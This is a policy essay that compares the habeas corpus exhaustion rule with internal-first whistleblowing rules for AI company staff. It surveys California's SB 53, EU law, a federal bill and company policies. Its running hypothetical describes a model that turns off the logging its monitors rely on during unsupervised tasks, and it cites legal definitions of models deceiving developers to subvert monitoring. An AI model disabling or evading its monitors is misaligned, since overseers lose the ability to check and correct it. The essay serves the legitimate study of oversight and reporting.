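# Must AI developer staff report safety concerns internally first? The habeas exhaustion rule as a model

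## The habeas exhaustion rule and its exceptions

People who work at artificial intelligence (AI) companies are often the first to learn that a system is unsafe. Whether they should have to tell the company before telling anyone else is a question about the order in which people use their remedies, and American law has long dealt with a similar question in habeas corpus cases. A prisoner convicted in a state court can ask a federal court for habeas corpus, a proceeding that challenges the legality of the detention, but must normally use the state courts' remedies first. Lawyers call this requirement exhaustion. Federal judges have worked on it since 1886, and much of the difficulty has come from deciding whether to make an exception for a prisoner who missed the state remedy because a warden stopped him, because he was ill, or because his lawyer got a date wrong.

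Consider an evaluator, an employee who tests models before release, at a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Two weeks before a launch, she finds that on long unsupervised tasks the new model sometimes turns off the logging that the company's monitors rely on. She repeats the test and gets the same result. Whom should she tell first? She could use an internal channel, a route inside the company for raising a concern, such as her manager, the compliance team, an anonymous line or a committee of the board. She could instead make an external report, which goes to a public authority entitled to receive it, such as a regulator, an attorney general or a legislature. Telling the press, campaigners or the public is public disclosure. An independent testing organisation is outside the company but has no public authority, so whether telling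 it counts as going outside depends on the wording of the rule.

### What "required" can mean

Saying that the evaluator is "required" to report internally first can mean three things. It may refer to a duty enforced by discipline, in which her contract or the staff handbook tells her to take safety problems to her manager, and the company may warn or dismiss her if she takes them elsewhere. It may refer to a condition of legal protection, in which she is free to call the regulator on the first day, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she has already used an internal channel. Retaliation is dismissal or any other harm that an employer does to a worker because of a report, and a report with this protection is called a protected disclosure. Or it may refer to a moral duty, since she may owe her colleagues a chance to correct their own mistake, whatever the handbook or the law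 says.

These can differ. A legislature might override the handbook and protect staff who report directly to a regulator, but the evaluator might still think she owed her team a day's warning.

A rule about the order of reporting doesn't determine whether a staff member has to report at all. It applies only to someone who has decided to report or has a duty to. A company could require its staff to report every serious fault but let them choose whom to tell, and a legislature could leave staff free to stay silent while protecting only those who report internally first.

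Habeas exhaustion is a condition of relief. No prisoner has to seek the writ, and nobody punishes a prisoner who files in federal court too early; the court just declines to grant relief. The closest counterpart for AI staff would be an internal-first rule that makes an internal report a condition of external reporting or of legal protection for it. The habeas cases offer little support for a different kind of rule, a handbook clause enforced by dismissal.

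### From conviction to federal petition

The sequence starts with a trial in a state court. After a conviction, the prisoner can appeal, in most states to an intermediate court and then to the state's highest court. Lawyers call this direct review. States also let prisoners challenge a conviction later in a separate proceeding, known as collateral or post-conviction review, which suits problems that the trial record does not show, such as incompetent defence counsel. The prisoner can then petition a federal district court, which considers whether the state is holding the prisoner in violation of the federal Constitution or other federal law. A mistake about state law alone is not grounds for federal relief.

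Judges created the exhaustion rule before Congress wrote it into law. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Wainwright v. Sykes* (1977), the defendant in *Ex parte Royall* (1886) asked a federal court to free him before his state trial, arguing that the statute he was charged under was unconstitutional. The justices held that federal courts had the power to intervene but should usually let the state case run its course first. They based this on comity, the respect one court system owes another.

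Congress codified the rule in 1948 in section 2254 of title 28 (*State custody; remedies in Federal courts*, 2013). Under subsection (b)(1), a federal court may not grant the writ unless the prisoner has exhausted the remedies available in the state's courts or the case falls within one of two exceptions. The first applies when there is "an absence of available State corrective process", meaning that the state has no proceeding that could hear the claim. The second applies when circumstances make the process "ineffective to protect the rights of the applicant", meaning that a proceeding exists but does not work. Lower federal courts have applied the second exception to years of unexplained delay by a state court.

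Both exceptions concern defects in the state's process. Judges added a separate excuse for prisoners who could not use a process that worked well for everyone else.

Under subsection (c), a prisoner has not exhausted state remedies if he still has the right under state law to raise the question "by any available procedure". Read literally, this could mean that exhaustion never ends in states that let prisoners file one habeas petition after another. Chief Judge Parker, who chaired the committee of judges that drafted the act, had argued in print for that result. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected his view in *Brown v. Allen* (1953). The justices thought Congress had not meant to require repetitious applications, and a prisoner whose claims the state courts had already decided on appeal did not also have to seek collateral review on the same evidence and issues.

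(A separate statute, the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996, makes prisoners use the prison's own grievance system before they sue over conditions. It is a different exhaustion rule with a different first forum.)

### Daniels and the sixty-first day

*Brown v. Allen* decided three North Carolina cases together. The most relevant here is *Daniels v. Allen*. A jury in Pitt County convicted two Black men of murder on June 6, 1949, and the court sentenced them to death. They had objected at trial that the authorities kept Black citizens off the juries and that the police had coerced their confessions. They gave notice of appeal, and the trial judge allowed them 60 days to serve the statement of the case on appeal. Their lawyer served it on day 61. According to *Sykes*, he had failed to mail the papers on the last permitted day and delivered them by hand the next day.

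The trial judge struck out the appeal. The state supreme court also refused to hear it, although it had the full trial record and the late statement. The court treated the deadline as mandatory and applied it to all appellants. The men tried other state routes without success and then asked a federal court for habeas corpus.

Justice Reed, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, ruled against the two condemned men, who lost federal review of their claims because a lawyer was one day late. North Carolina had given them a trial court that heard their objections and what he called "an adequate and easily-complied-with method of appeal". They had lawyers of their own choosing throughout. He thought that letting habeas corpus replace the appeal they had missed would subvert the state's whole system of criminal justice. Justices Black, Frankfurter and Douglas dissented.

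Reed wrote that habeas corpus remains open to other prisoners after the time for appeal has passed if they had no opportunity to appeal "because of lack of counsel, incapacity, or some interference by officials". Two pages later he shortened this to "some interference or incapacity", the wording used for the holding in the syllabus.

He did not define interference or incapacity, so their meaning has to be inferred from the three cases he cited in a footnote. In *Dowd v. Cook* (1951), Indiana prison officials, applying prison rules, kept a prisoner from sending out his appeal papers before the deadline. This is the plainest form of interference, since the custodian blocks the remedy and the state then relies on the missed deadline. In *De Meerleer v. Michigan* (1947), a court arraigned a seventeen-year-old who had no lawyer and sentenced him to life the same day. *Johnson v. Zerbst* (1938)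 concerned a federal prisoner who had also stood trial without a lawyer. These last two cases are mainly about lack of counsel, though a boy facing a court alone comes close to incapacity. None of the three was decided on the basis of illness or mental disability, so anyone who relies on the incapacity exception has little support from the Court beyond the word itself.

### Exhaustion and procedural default

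The opinion in *Brown* is not quite consistent, because it uses "exhaustion" for two different rules. Near the beginning, Reed wrote that the prisoners in all three cases had exhausted the required state procedure. At the end, he denied Daniels relief because the statute requires exhaustion, and showing that the time for appeal had passed was not enough.

Under exhaustion in the strict sense, a prisoner who still has a state remedy open on the day of the federal filing must use it before returning to federal court. Procedural default applies when the prisoner missed or misused a state remedy that has since closed, and the claim is lost unless some excuse applies. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Coleman v. Thompson* (1991) that a prisoner who has defaulted meets the technical requirements for exhaustion, because no state remedy remains available. Without the default rule, any prisoner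 could satisfy the exhaustion rule by letting the state deadlines pass.

Justice Stevens made the same point more sharply in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *O'Sullivan v. Boerckel* (1999). He described exhaustion as a rule about timing and default as a rule about waiver, and complained that the majority had confused them. The majority said it did not disagree with his general description of how the two doctrines fit together, only with his result.

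The same distinction applies to AI staff and affects how harsh an internal-first rule would be. Suppose the evaluator goes to a regulator while the company's own reporting line is still open to her. Under a pure timing rule, the regulator would send her back to report internally, and she could return later. Under a default rule, if she missed a step in the company's procedure, she would permanently lose the external route or her protection for using it. A proposal for "exhaustion" that doesn't specify which rule it means omits what matters most to the person deciding whether to go to a regulator.

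### What excuses a default

The test for excusing a default has changed a good deal since 1953, first in the prisoners' favour and then against them.

*Fay v. Noia* (1963) overturned the *Daniels* holding. Charles Noia and two other men were convicted in New York in 1942. His codefendants appealed and later won reversals because their confessions had been coerced. Noia had not appealed. He was serving a life sentence, and a successful appeal could have led to a new trial and a death sentence, so he faced what the justices called a "grisly choice". The U.S. Supreme Court held that exhaustion covered only those remedies still open when the prisoner files in federal court, and that Noia's missed appeal was not an intelligent and understanding waiver. A federal judge could turn away a prisoner who had deliberately bypassed the state courts, but not one who had missed an appeal through oversight.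 Under that test, the one-day delay in *Daniels* would not have barred federal review.

According to the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and education agency, *Fay* came at the end of a trend from the 1940s to the 1960s in which the justices widened prisoners' access to federal courts and many more prisoners began to use it. The justices started narrowing that access soon afterwards.

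In *Wainwright v. Sykes*, the U.S. Supreme Court extended to ordinary trials a test from earlier cases about late challenges to grand juries. John Sykes had told Florida police that he shot a man, and his lawyer did not object at trial when the officers repeated this to the jury, though Florida's rules required the objection by then at the latest. Sykes later said that he had not understood the warnings about his right to silence. Under *Fay* he would have had a hearing, since nothing suggested that he or his lawyer had deliberately held back the objection. The Court dropped the deliberate-bypass test for such cases and required the prisoner to show "cause" for the default and actual "prejudice" from the alleged violation. Justice Rehnquist worried about "sandbagging", in which a defence lawyer might keep a constitutional objection in reserve, gamble on an acquittal, and raise the objection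 in federal court if the gamble failed.

Under *Fay*, a default barred federal review only if the prisoner had chosen it. *Sykes* shifted the burden to the prisoner, who now had to show "cause" for the default to obtain review. The justices left the meaning of "cause" for later cases.

The U.S. Supreme Court explained what counts as "cause" for failing to follow a state's procedural rule in *Murray v. Carrier* (1986). Clifford Carrier's lawyer had listed a claim about the victim's statements to the police in his notice of appeal but, without consulting Carrier, left it out of the petition that the Virginia court considered. Carrier said the omission was a mistake, and the federal appeals court sent the case back for a judge to determine whether it was. Justice O'Connor held that it didn't matter, because a lawyer's mistake is not cause. The prisoner must ordinarily show that "some objective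 factor external to the defense" impeded the effort to comply with the state's rule. For example, the factual or legal basis of the claim might not have been reasonably available at the time, or "some interference by officials", a phrase she took from *Brown*, might have made compliance impracticable. She did not claim that these examples were complete. Incompetent representation also counts, but only when it is so poor that it violates the constitutional right to counsel, because the Constitution then makes the state answerable for it.

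Prejudice is a separate requirement that is hard to meet. The error must have worked to the prisoner's "actual and substantial disadvantage", and a mere possibility of harm is not enough.

Officials can interfere with a prisoner's claim simply by hiding evidence. In *Amadeo v. Zant* (1988), county officials had concealed a memorandum that showed a scheme to keep Black people and women off juries. The defence did not know about the document, and the Supreme Court accepted the concealment as cause for failing to raise the issue in time. This is the closest habeas parallel to a company that hides test results from an employee who would have reported them.

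*Coleman* completed the shift from the *Fay* test to the *Sykes* test. Roger Keith Coleman, whom a Virginia jury had sentenced to death, lost in a state post-conviction court, and his lawyers filed the notice of appeal after 33 days, three days past the limit. Virginia conceded that he had not knowingly given up the appeal, so the choice between the two tests decided the case. The U.S. Supreme Court applied the *Sykes* test, cause and prejudice, to every default of this kind, including the loss of a whole appeal, and said that *Fay* had undervalued state procedure. It held Coleman responsible for the late filing because a lawyer is the client's agent, and the state is not responsible for a lawyer's mistakes in state post-conviction proceedings, where prisoners have no constitutional right to a lawyer.

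The justices have since softened this in places, though the main rule stands. In *Maples v. Thomas* (2012), they found cause where a prisoner's lawyers had abandoned him without telling him, reasoning that lawyers who have stopped acting for a client are no longer his agents. In *Martinez v. Ryan* (2012), they allowed poor post-conviction representation to excuse the default of a claim that trial counsel had been ineffective, but only where state law had put off that claim to the post-conviction stage.

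Applied to the evaluator, the *Carrier* test would excuse her failure to report internally if the company shut the anonymous line or hid the evidence from her, but not if she misread the reporting policy. The test depends on who caused the failure and hardly at all on how reasonable it was.

Incapacity is hard to use as an excuse under such a test. *Brown* listed it alongside interference, but *Carrier* requires something external, and illness is internal to a person. *Expanding Cause* (Marcin, 2023) considers a prisoner whose severe psychiatric impairment prevented compliance with a state rule. The Supreme Court has never listed every valid excuse, and litigants and scholars have often argued that such an impairment is an objective factor external to the defence. That argument is somewhat strained, since it must treat a person's own mind as something outside the person's case. A drafter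 who wants a reporting rule to cover an employee on medical leave, or one too unwell to face an internal investigation, would do better to copy *Brown*'s 1953 wording than *Carrier*'s 1986 wording.

Under *Carrier*, there is another exception for extraordinary cases. A prisoner who cannot show cause for missing the step may still win the writ if a constitutional violation has probably led to the conviction of an innocent person. The U.S. Supreme Court sent Carrier's case back on this basis so that a court could check whether the victim's statements would establish his innocence. A grave legal error is not enough by itself. In *Engle v. Isaac* (1982), prisoners challenged a jury instruction that made the accused prove self-defence, and the Court applied the cause and prejudice test even though such an error could affect the accuracy of the verdict.

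### How much state review is enough

Even a prisoner who meets every deadline needs to know how far to appeal in state court before turning to federal court. Darren Boerckel took several claims to the Illinois Appellate Court and lost. He then asked the Illinois Supreme Court, which was free to refuse the case, to review only three issues. In federal court he raised three other claims that he had made in the appellate court but left out of his request to the state supreme court. He argued, sensibly, that the state supreme court had said it wanted cases of general importance, and that his claims were routine complaints of error.

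The U.S. Supreme Court majority held that he should have included them anyway. A prisoner must invoke "one complete round of the State's established appellate review process", and in Illinois a request for discretionary review was a normal part of that round. The time for making the request had long passed, so Boerckel had defaulted the three claims. Prisoners need not pursue extraordinary remedies outside the usual process, and a state can shorten the round by declaring a remedy unavailable. South Carolina's highest court had already announced that prisoners there need not petition it before going to federal court, and the majority said that nothing in the exhaustion doctrine required federal judges to ignore such a rule.

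The prisoner must also "fairly present" the claim in each appropriate state court, in a way that alerts the judges to its federal nature, a requirement Justice Breyer restated in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baldwin v. Reese*. Mentioning unfairness in passing does not count. An internal-first rule would need a similar standard, because "raising it internally" could loosely describe either a remark to a manager over lunch or a written report with test logs attached.

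A prisoner who is sure that the state courts will reject his claim must usually still take it to them first. In *Duckworth v. Serrano* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court kept the exception for futility narrow. It applies only if the state offers no opportunity for redress, or if the process is "so clearly deficient as to render futile any effort to obtain relief". A federal appeals court had granted relief to an Indiana prisoner on a claim that he had never put to the state courts, because it thought the violation was clear. The justices reversed and declined to create an exception for clear violations, so the prisoner had to go first to the state courts, which might well have granted relief themselves.

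*Engle* reached a similar result on procedural default. The Ohio prisoners argued that objecting to the self-defence instruction would have been pointless because the state's courts had long approved it. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that a defendant may not bypass the state courts just because he expects them to be unsympathetic, and that a court that has rejected an argument before may change its mind. Applied unchanged, this rule would be hard on the evaluator, who would have to warn management again even if she knew it had dismissed two similar warnings this year.

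### The one-year limit

For most of this history, prisoners had no fixed deadline for filing the federal petition. Congress set one in 1996, in section 2244(d) of the same title. A state prisoner now has one year, normally counted from the date direct review ends or the time for seeking it expires.

A one-year deadline would conflict with the exhaustion rule if the clock kept running while state courts deliberated. Subsection (d)(2) therefore excludes the time during which a "properly filed" application for state post-conviction or other collateral review is pending. If a prisoner waits four months after his direct appeal ends and then files a state petition that takes two years to decide, the four months count against him but the two years do not, so he has eight months left to file the federal petition. In *Pace v. DiGuglielmo* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a petition the state court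 rejects as late was never properly filed and so does not stop the clock.

The year can also start later. Under subsection (d)(1)(B), if state action that violated federal law prevented the prisoner from filing, the year runs from the day that obstacle is removed. Other provisions start the year later if the Supreme Court has newly recognised a right and made it retroactive, or if the prisoner could not have discovered the facts behind the claim sooner with due diligence. The provision on obstacles covers much the same conduct as the interference exception in *Brown*, but it only delays the deadline and does not excuse the prisoner from filing. If a prison unlawfully withholds a man's legal papers for three years and he cannot file without them, he has a year from the day he gets them back.

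## What AI staff may report today, and to whom

Few AI employees have to tell their company about a safety problem before they tell a public authority. California's law on frontier developers sets no such condition, and the European Union considered one and dropped it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies on raising concerns that leave employees free to report lawbreaking to government. New York does have an internal-first rule, in a general employment statute. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects an employee who reports a violation or a public danger to a public body only if she has made a good-faith effort to notify her employer. Since 2022 the statute has waived that step in several situations, including when the danger is imminent and serious or when the employee reasonably believes a supervisor would destroy evidence.

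The evaluator's position depends partly on where she works. In San Francisco, she can report a serious enough finding to the state attorney general on the day she repeats the test. In Manhattan, she should tell a manager first or be ready to show a court why she didn't.

### California's SB 53

The most specific law on the subject is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

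The whistleblower chapter protects only a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such an incident could be a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone, or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that leads to injury or property damage. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The evaluator very likely qualifies because her job is to test for this kind of behaviour, but an engineer on the billing system who happens to see the same logs does not.

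A covered employee may report if she has reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, or that a developer has violated SB 53's rules. A risk is catastrophic only if it involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped to make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

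The evaluator would have some trouble showing a danger of that size. A model that turns off logging may well be evading control, but she would have to connect the behaviour to deaths or losses on this scale, and so far she has only a repeatable test. She could report a violation without having to predict a disaster. Large frontier developers must publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about that risk. If the company promises working monitors in its framework and then launches without them, she has a violation to report.

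She can take either kind of report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The statute lists these recipients as alternatives, in no required order. It also forbids frontier developers from adopting or enforcing any rule, policy or contract that prevents such a disclosure. A handbook clause that made her wait for an internal review to finish would probably violate that ban. California therefore has neither a timing rule nor a default rule like those in habeas law.

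Oddly, the whistleblower chapter does not name the state's Office of Emergency Services as a recipient, even though developers must file their incident reports with that office and it must also provide a way for the public to report incidents. A covered employee who wrote to the office directly would probably have to rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 preserves that law for everyone, including staff who are not covered employees, so the billing engineer could still report a suspected violation of the act. But section 1102.5 is about violations of law, so it would help him much less with a danger that broke no rule.

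SB 53 regulates internal reporting by placing duties on the company. A large frontier developer must give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously, and an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it. Each month, the company must update the employee who made the report on the investigation and any actions taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must also share each report and response with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. It must notify every covered employee of these rights, through either a workplace posting or a yearly written notice that the employee acknowledges.

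Employee reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised, aggregated information about them each year, which should give outsiders their first idea of how often staff make such reports.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the secure channel and the posted notices. Critics of the final text object that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The California Legislature's analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), dates the Assembly's amendments to September 5, 2025, just over three weeks before the governor signed the bill. The enacted definition covers only employees, which on an ordinary reading leaves out contractors and unpaid advisers, and only those employees whose work concerns the risk of critical incidents. People in security,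 infrastructure or product roles may notice a danger first, but they would have to argue that their job fits the definition.

### The European order of channels

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 encourages internal reports but does not require them. Under Article 7, member states must encourage people to use internal channels before external ones where the organisation can deal with the breach effectively and the person sees no risk of retaliation. Article 10 lets people report to a public authority either after an internal report or directly, without losing protection. The European Commission's 2018 proposal would have required an internal report first, with exceptions, but the Parliament and the member states dropped that rule during negotiations.

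Article 11 requires each member state to designate authorities to receive reports. These authorities must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases.

The Directive is much stricter about public disclosure. Article 15 protects a person who goes public after reporting to an authority, with or without an earlier internal report, if nobody took appropriate action in time. It also protects someone who had reasonable grounds to believe that the breach posed an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. Finally, it covers a person who would risk retaliation by reporting to the authority, or who had little prospect of an effective response, for example because someone might conceal evidence or the authority was colluding with the wrongdoer.

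This has a similar structure to habeas exhaustion and its exceptions, but the forum that comes first is a public authority, not the company. An unanswered internal report is not enough to protect someone who then calls a newspaper. OpenAI (2026) summarizes EU law more loosely in an appendix to its Raising Concerns Policy, where it writes that public disclosure may be protected after a person has reported "internally and/or to a competent authority". An employee who relied on the "or" could be unprotected.

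The Directive protects current employees and other groups, including former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders, volunteers and "facilitators" (people who help someone report), according to the same appendix. However, it covers only breaches of EU law in specified fields, so it does not cover a danger that breaches no rule.

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act adds breaches of the Act to those fields from August 2, 2026, the Act's general starting date. Before then, the Directive protected an engineer who reported a breach of the Act only if the facts also involved a field it already covered, such as product safety or data protection. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems, but it proposed no change to the whistleblowing provision or its starting date.

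That same month the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the Act. People can use it anonymously and in any official EU language, and the office can ask them follow-up questions without learning who they are. For about the first eight months after the tool opened, the Directive did not protect staff who used it for reports that concerned only the AI Act.

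### Bills in Washington and New York

No U.S. federal statute yet deals specifically with AI whistleblowers. The main proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S.1792, which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and was still there in July 2026, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page. The House version, H.R.3460, went to the Committee on Education and Workforce and had received no votes as of January 2026, according to another tracker, Bill Sponsor's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page.

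The bill would cover more people than SB 53. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) compared its text with best practice elsewhere on behalf of two non-profits, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment. They support the bill and want Congress to strengthen it. By their account, it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role, who report a violation of federal law connected with AI or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. These workers would not have to report inside the company first. They could go to the attorney general, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

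The bill might still lead staff to report internally first, because it protects reports about a danger only where there has been a "failure to appropriately respond" to it. Gitau and colleagues object that a whistleblower would have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. They add that the bill does not define the phrase and that no other federal whistleblower law uses it.

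The phrase also affects the order of reporting, because a company can hardly fail to respond to a danger it doesn't know about. If the evaluator called a regulator on the first day, the company could argue that it had no chance to respond, and she might then have to show that managers already knew of the problem from someone else. A cautious lawyer would tell her to report internally and keep a copy. The bill could therefore work as an internal-first rule for dangers, with no deadline for the company and no stated exceptions, although its sponsors may not have intended this. The problem doesn't arise for violations of federal law.

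Gitau and colleagues identify other gaps in the bill. A report that a company had broken SB 53 would not count as a report of a violation, because the bill covers only federal law. It also leaves out the staff of independent organisations that test models for a developer, since they are neither the developer's employees nor its contractors. The bill has no provision on public disclosure.

Broader AI bills could also change the position in California. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, has its own section against retaliation towards AI whistleblowers. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft came from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan and would displace state AI laws for three years.

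In the Senate, the majority leader John Thune, the Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a plan to make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block certain releases, and override state AI laws. The senators had published no text by mid-September. Two weeks later the talks were at a standstill, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session after the November election. The effect on Californian staff depends greatly on whether such a bill overrides only the safety duties in SB 53 or the whistleblower chapter too. If it overrode only the duties, staff could still report dangers, but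 the company would have few state rules left to violate.

In late September, *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) reported on a package of AI legislation from the City Council. The package includes a pilot incentive programme for AI whistleblowers, which WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI* called the first in the nation. The council arranged a hearing for all 51 members on October 5. According to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026), officials from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were due to testify alongside former employees of the first three. Speaker Julie Menin said that whistleblowers "deserve to be protected, rewarded and heard" and invited current and former staff to come forward, on the record or confidentially. The programme was still a proposal at that stage. If it passes, the city would reward people for reports that state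 law, because of its notice rule, might not protect.

### The companies' written policies

OpenAI published its current policy on January 12, 2026. It covers everyone who works for the company, including interns, agents and outside workers, and it separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns". Misconduct means breaking a law or a company policy, or creating a health and safety risk in the workplace. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. This definition is far broader than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, and it covers the evaluator's finding about the logging.

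OpenAI says it "strongly" encourages staff to use internal channels. It also tells them they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and need not notify the company in advance. Its examples include the Securities and Exchange Commission, Congress and the California attorney general's hotline. It promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports to an outside authority in good faith.

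The policy's only real internal-first rule is in a footnote about outside workers. Under it, they should take concerns about misconduct to their primary employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI's own employees or is an emergency. This resembles an exhaustion rule with exceptions, but it governs only whether a contractor tells the staffing firm or OpenAI first. Contractors remain free to go to an authority.

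OpenAI handles an internal report differently depending on whether it labels the report misconduct or a safety concern. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and give an update within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances. After a check for conflicts of interest, investigators from compliance, employee relations or security gather documents and interview people. For a safety concern, the compliance team reviews the matter with subject experts. They may conclude that the right people are already making the decision, or they may escalate the concern to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. It gives no deadline and promises only to tell the person who raised the concern when the review has ended.

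There is a fair reason for the difference, since whether someone falsified an expense claim is a question of fact, while whether a model is safe enough to launch is often a judgement on which honest people disagree. But it leaves the evaluator with the slower and vaguer procedure for the more dangerous problem, and her launch is two weeks away. SB 53 helps in part, because its monthly updates apply if she is a covered employee reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, but the first update could arrive after the launch.

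Anthropic's policy is narrower. It covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments on catastrophic risk. The first public version appeared in December 2025, and AIWI called it partial in the title of its assessment, *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Anthropic released a revised version to staff in February 2026 and posted it publicly on March 24, according to a page it has kept updating since the scaling policy first came out (Anthropic, 2023). The revision added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

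Anthropic writes in the policy that it hopes staff will "come to us first", but it does not forbid them to report violations of law to government. "Violations of law" is narrower than OpenAI's "concerns", which could matter because a breach of the scaling policy breaks the company's own rules but not always the law. In California a breach often will be illegal, because SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with its published framework. Elsewhere, an Anthropic employee who finds a lawful but alarming risk has a less explicit assurance than an OpenAI employee would.

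The companies also differ in who investigates reports. Under the version of its scaling policy in force until early 2026, Anthropic sent anonymous reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. Reports about that officer could go to the board. At OpenAI, the compliance team investigates reports. That team is somewhat further from the launch decision but still answers to the company.

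AIWI had sent OpenAI detailed criticism of its 2024 policy, but judged the new one the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI is also campaigning for other AI companies to publish theirs. Much less is public about the policies of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI), and least about xAI's. Google and Meta publish general codes of conduct that list internal contacts and forbid retaliation, but these are not written for someone worried about a model's behaviour. Any of these companies that meets SB 53's thresholds must give its covered employees an anonymous reporting process and a notice of their rights, but the statute does not require the company to disclose that process to outsiders.

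### Publication with the company's consent

In September 2026 OpenAI added a procedure that can lead to a public report. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* explains how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. With the framework, OpenAI published six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

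Staff may ask for a case to be published, and the company decides. The evaluator could submit her logging result, and if OpenAI agreed, researchers and regulators would read about it without her having leaked anything. This route is useful for findings that are interesting and only moderately embarrassing. It is least reliable when publication would delay a launch or contradict something the company has said, which is when she most needs it. The framework is voluntary, and a refusal doesn't give her permission to publish the result herself.

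### Outside evaluators and the press

Nearly all of these guarantees cover reports to public authorities. SB 53 names the attorney general and federal authorities, the federal bill adds Congress, and OpenAI's list of outside authorities includes only government bodies. None of them mentions independent testing organisations, which may be better able than a state attorney general's office to tell whether a model is evading its monitors.

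If the evaluator sends her test logs to an outside laboratory without permission, she would find it hard to defend doing so. OpenAI lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct, which covers a testing organisation unless the company has authorised the exchange. When it announced the policy, OpenAI (2026) also said that its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures. Test logs from an unreleased model could easily contain trade secrets. She might do better to ask the laboratory a general question that reveals nothing confidential, but the laboratory could then tell her little about this particular model.

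Staff at the outside laboratory have a similar problem. Suppose one of them finds that a developer has reported only the favourable half of the laboratory's results. He isn't the developer's employee, so SB 53 probably doesn't protect him, and the federal bill, as Gitau and colleagues read it, wouldn't either. They propose extending the bill to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They would also protect public disclosure when earlier reports have failed, when reporting would be futile or would lead to retaliation or concealment, or when the danger is imminent and serious. A failed report would meet the first condition whether it was made internally or to an authority.

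## The case for requiring internal reports first

Supporters of an internal-first rule want the evaluator to give her company a fair chance to correct the fault before she brings in a public authority. Most accept that she may report outside the company if it does nothing. Some of their arguments are strong against calling a newspaper but weak against reporting to a regulator that must keep the report confidential.

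### Speed and context

A company that receives an internal report can act at once. If the evaluator tells her manager on Monday that the model turns off its logging, an engineer can look into it on Tuesday, and an executive can postpone the launch. An attorney general's office doesn't have the model and would have to start by writing to the company. The EU's Whistleblower Directive encourages internal reports for this reason. Its Recital 47, which appears in a judgment published by BAILII, says that information should quickly reach "those closest to the source of the problem". Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, argues in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that good internal systems detect risks early and stop small issues from becoming crises.

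The need for a quick repair is a good reason to tell the company promptly, but only weakly supports telling it first. The evaluator could write to her manager and the attorney general within the same hour, and the engineer would still start on Tuesday. To justify a waiting period, supporters must also argue that an outside report slows the repair, perhaps because lawyers take over and engineers stop putting things in writing. That could happen, but outside reports can also speed companies up. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rules on paying for tips, the law firm Goodwin, in *SEC Approves Final Whistleblower Rules Under Dodd-Frank* (2011), advised companies to plan for rapid internal investigations because the SEC might hear of a problem before they did.

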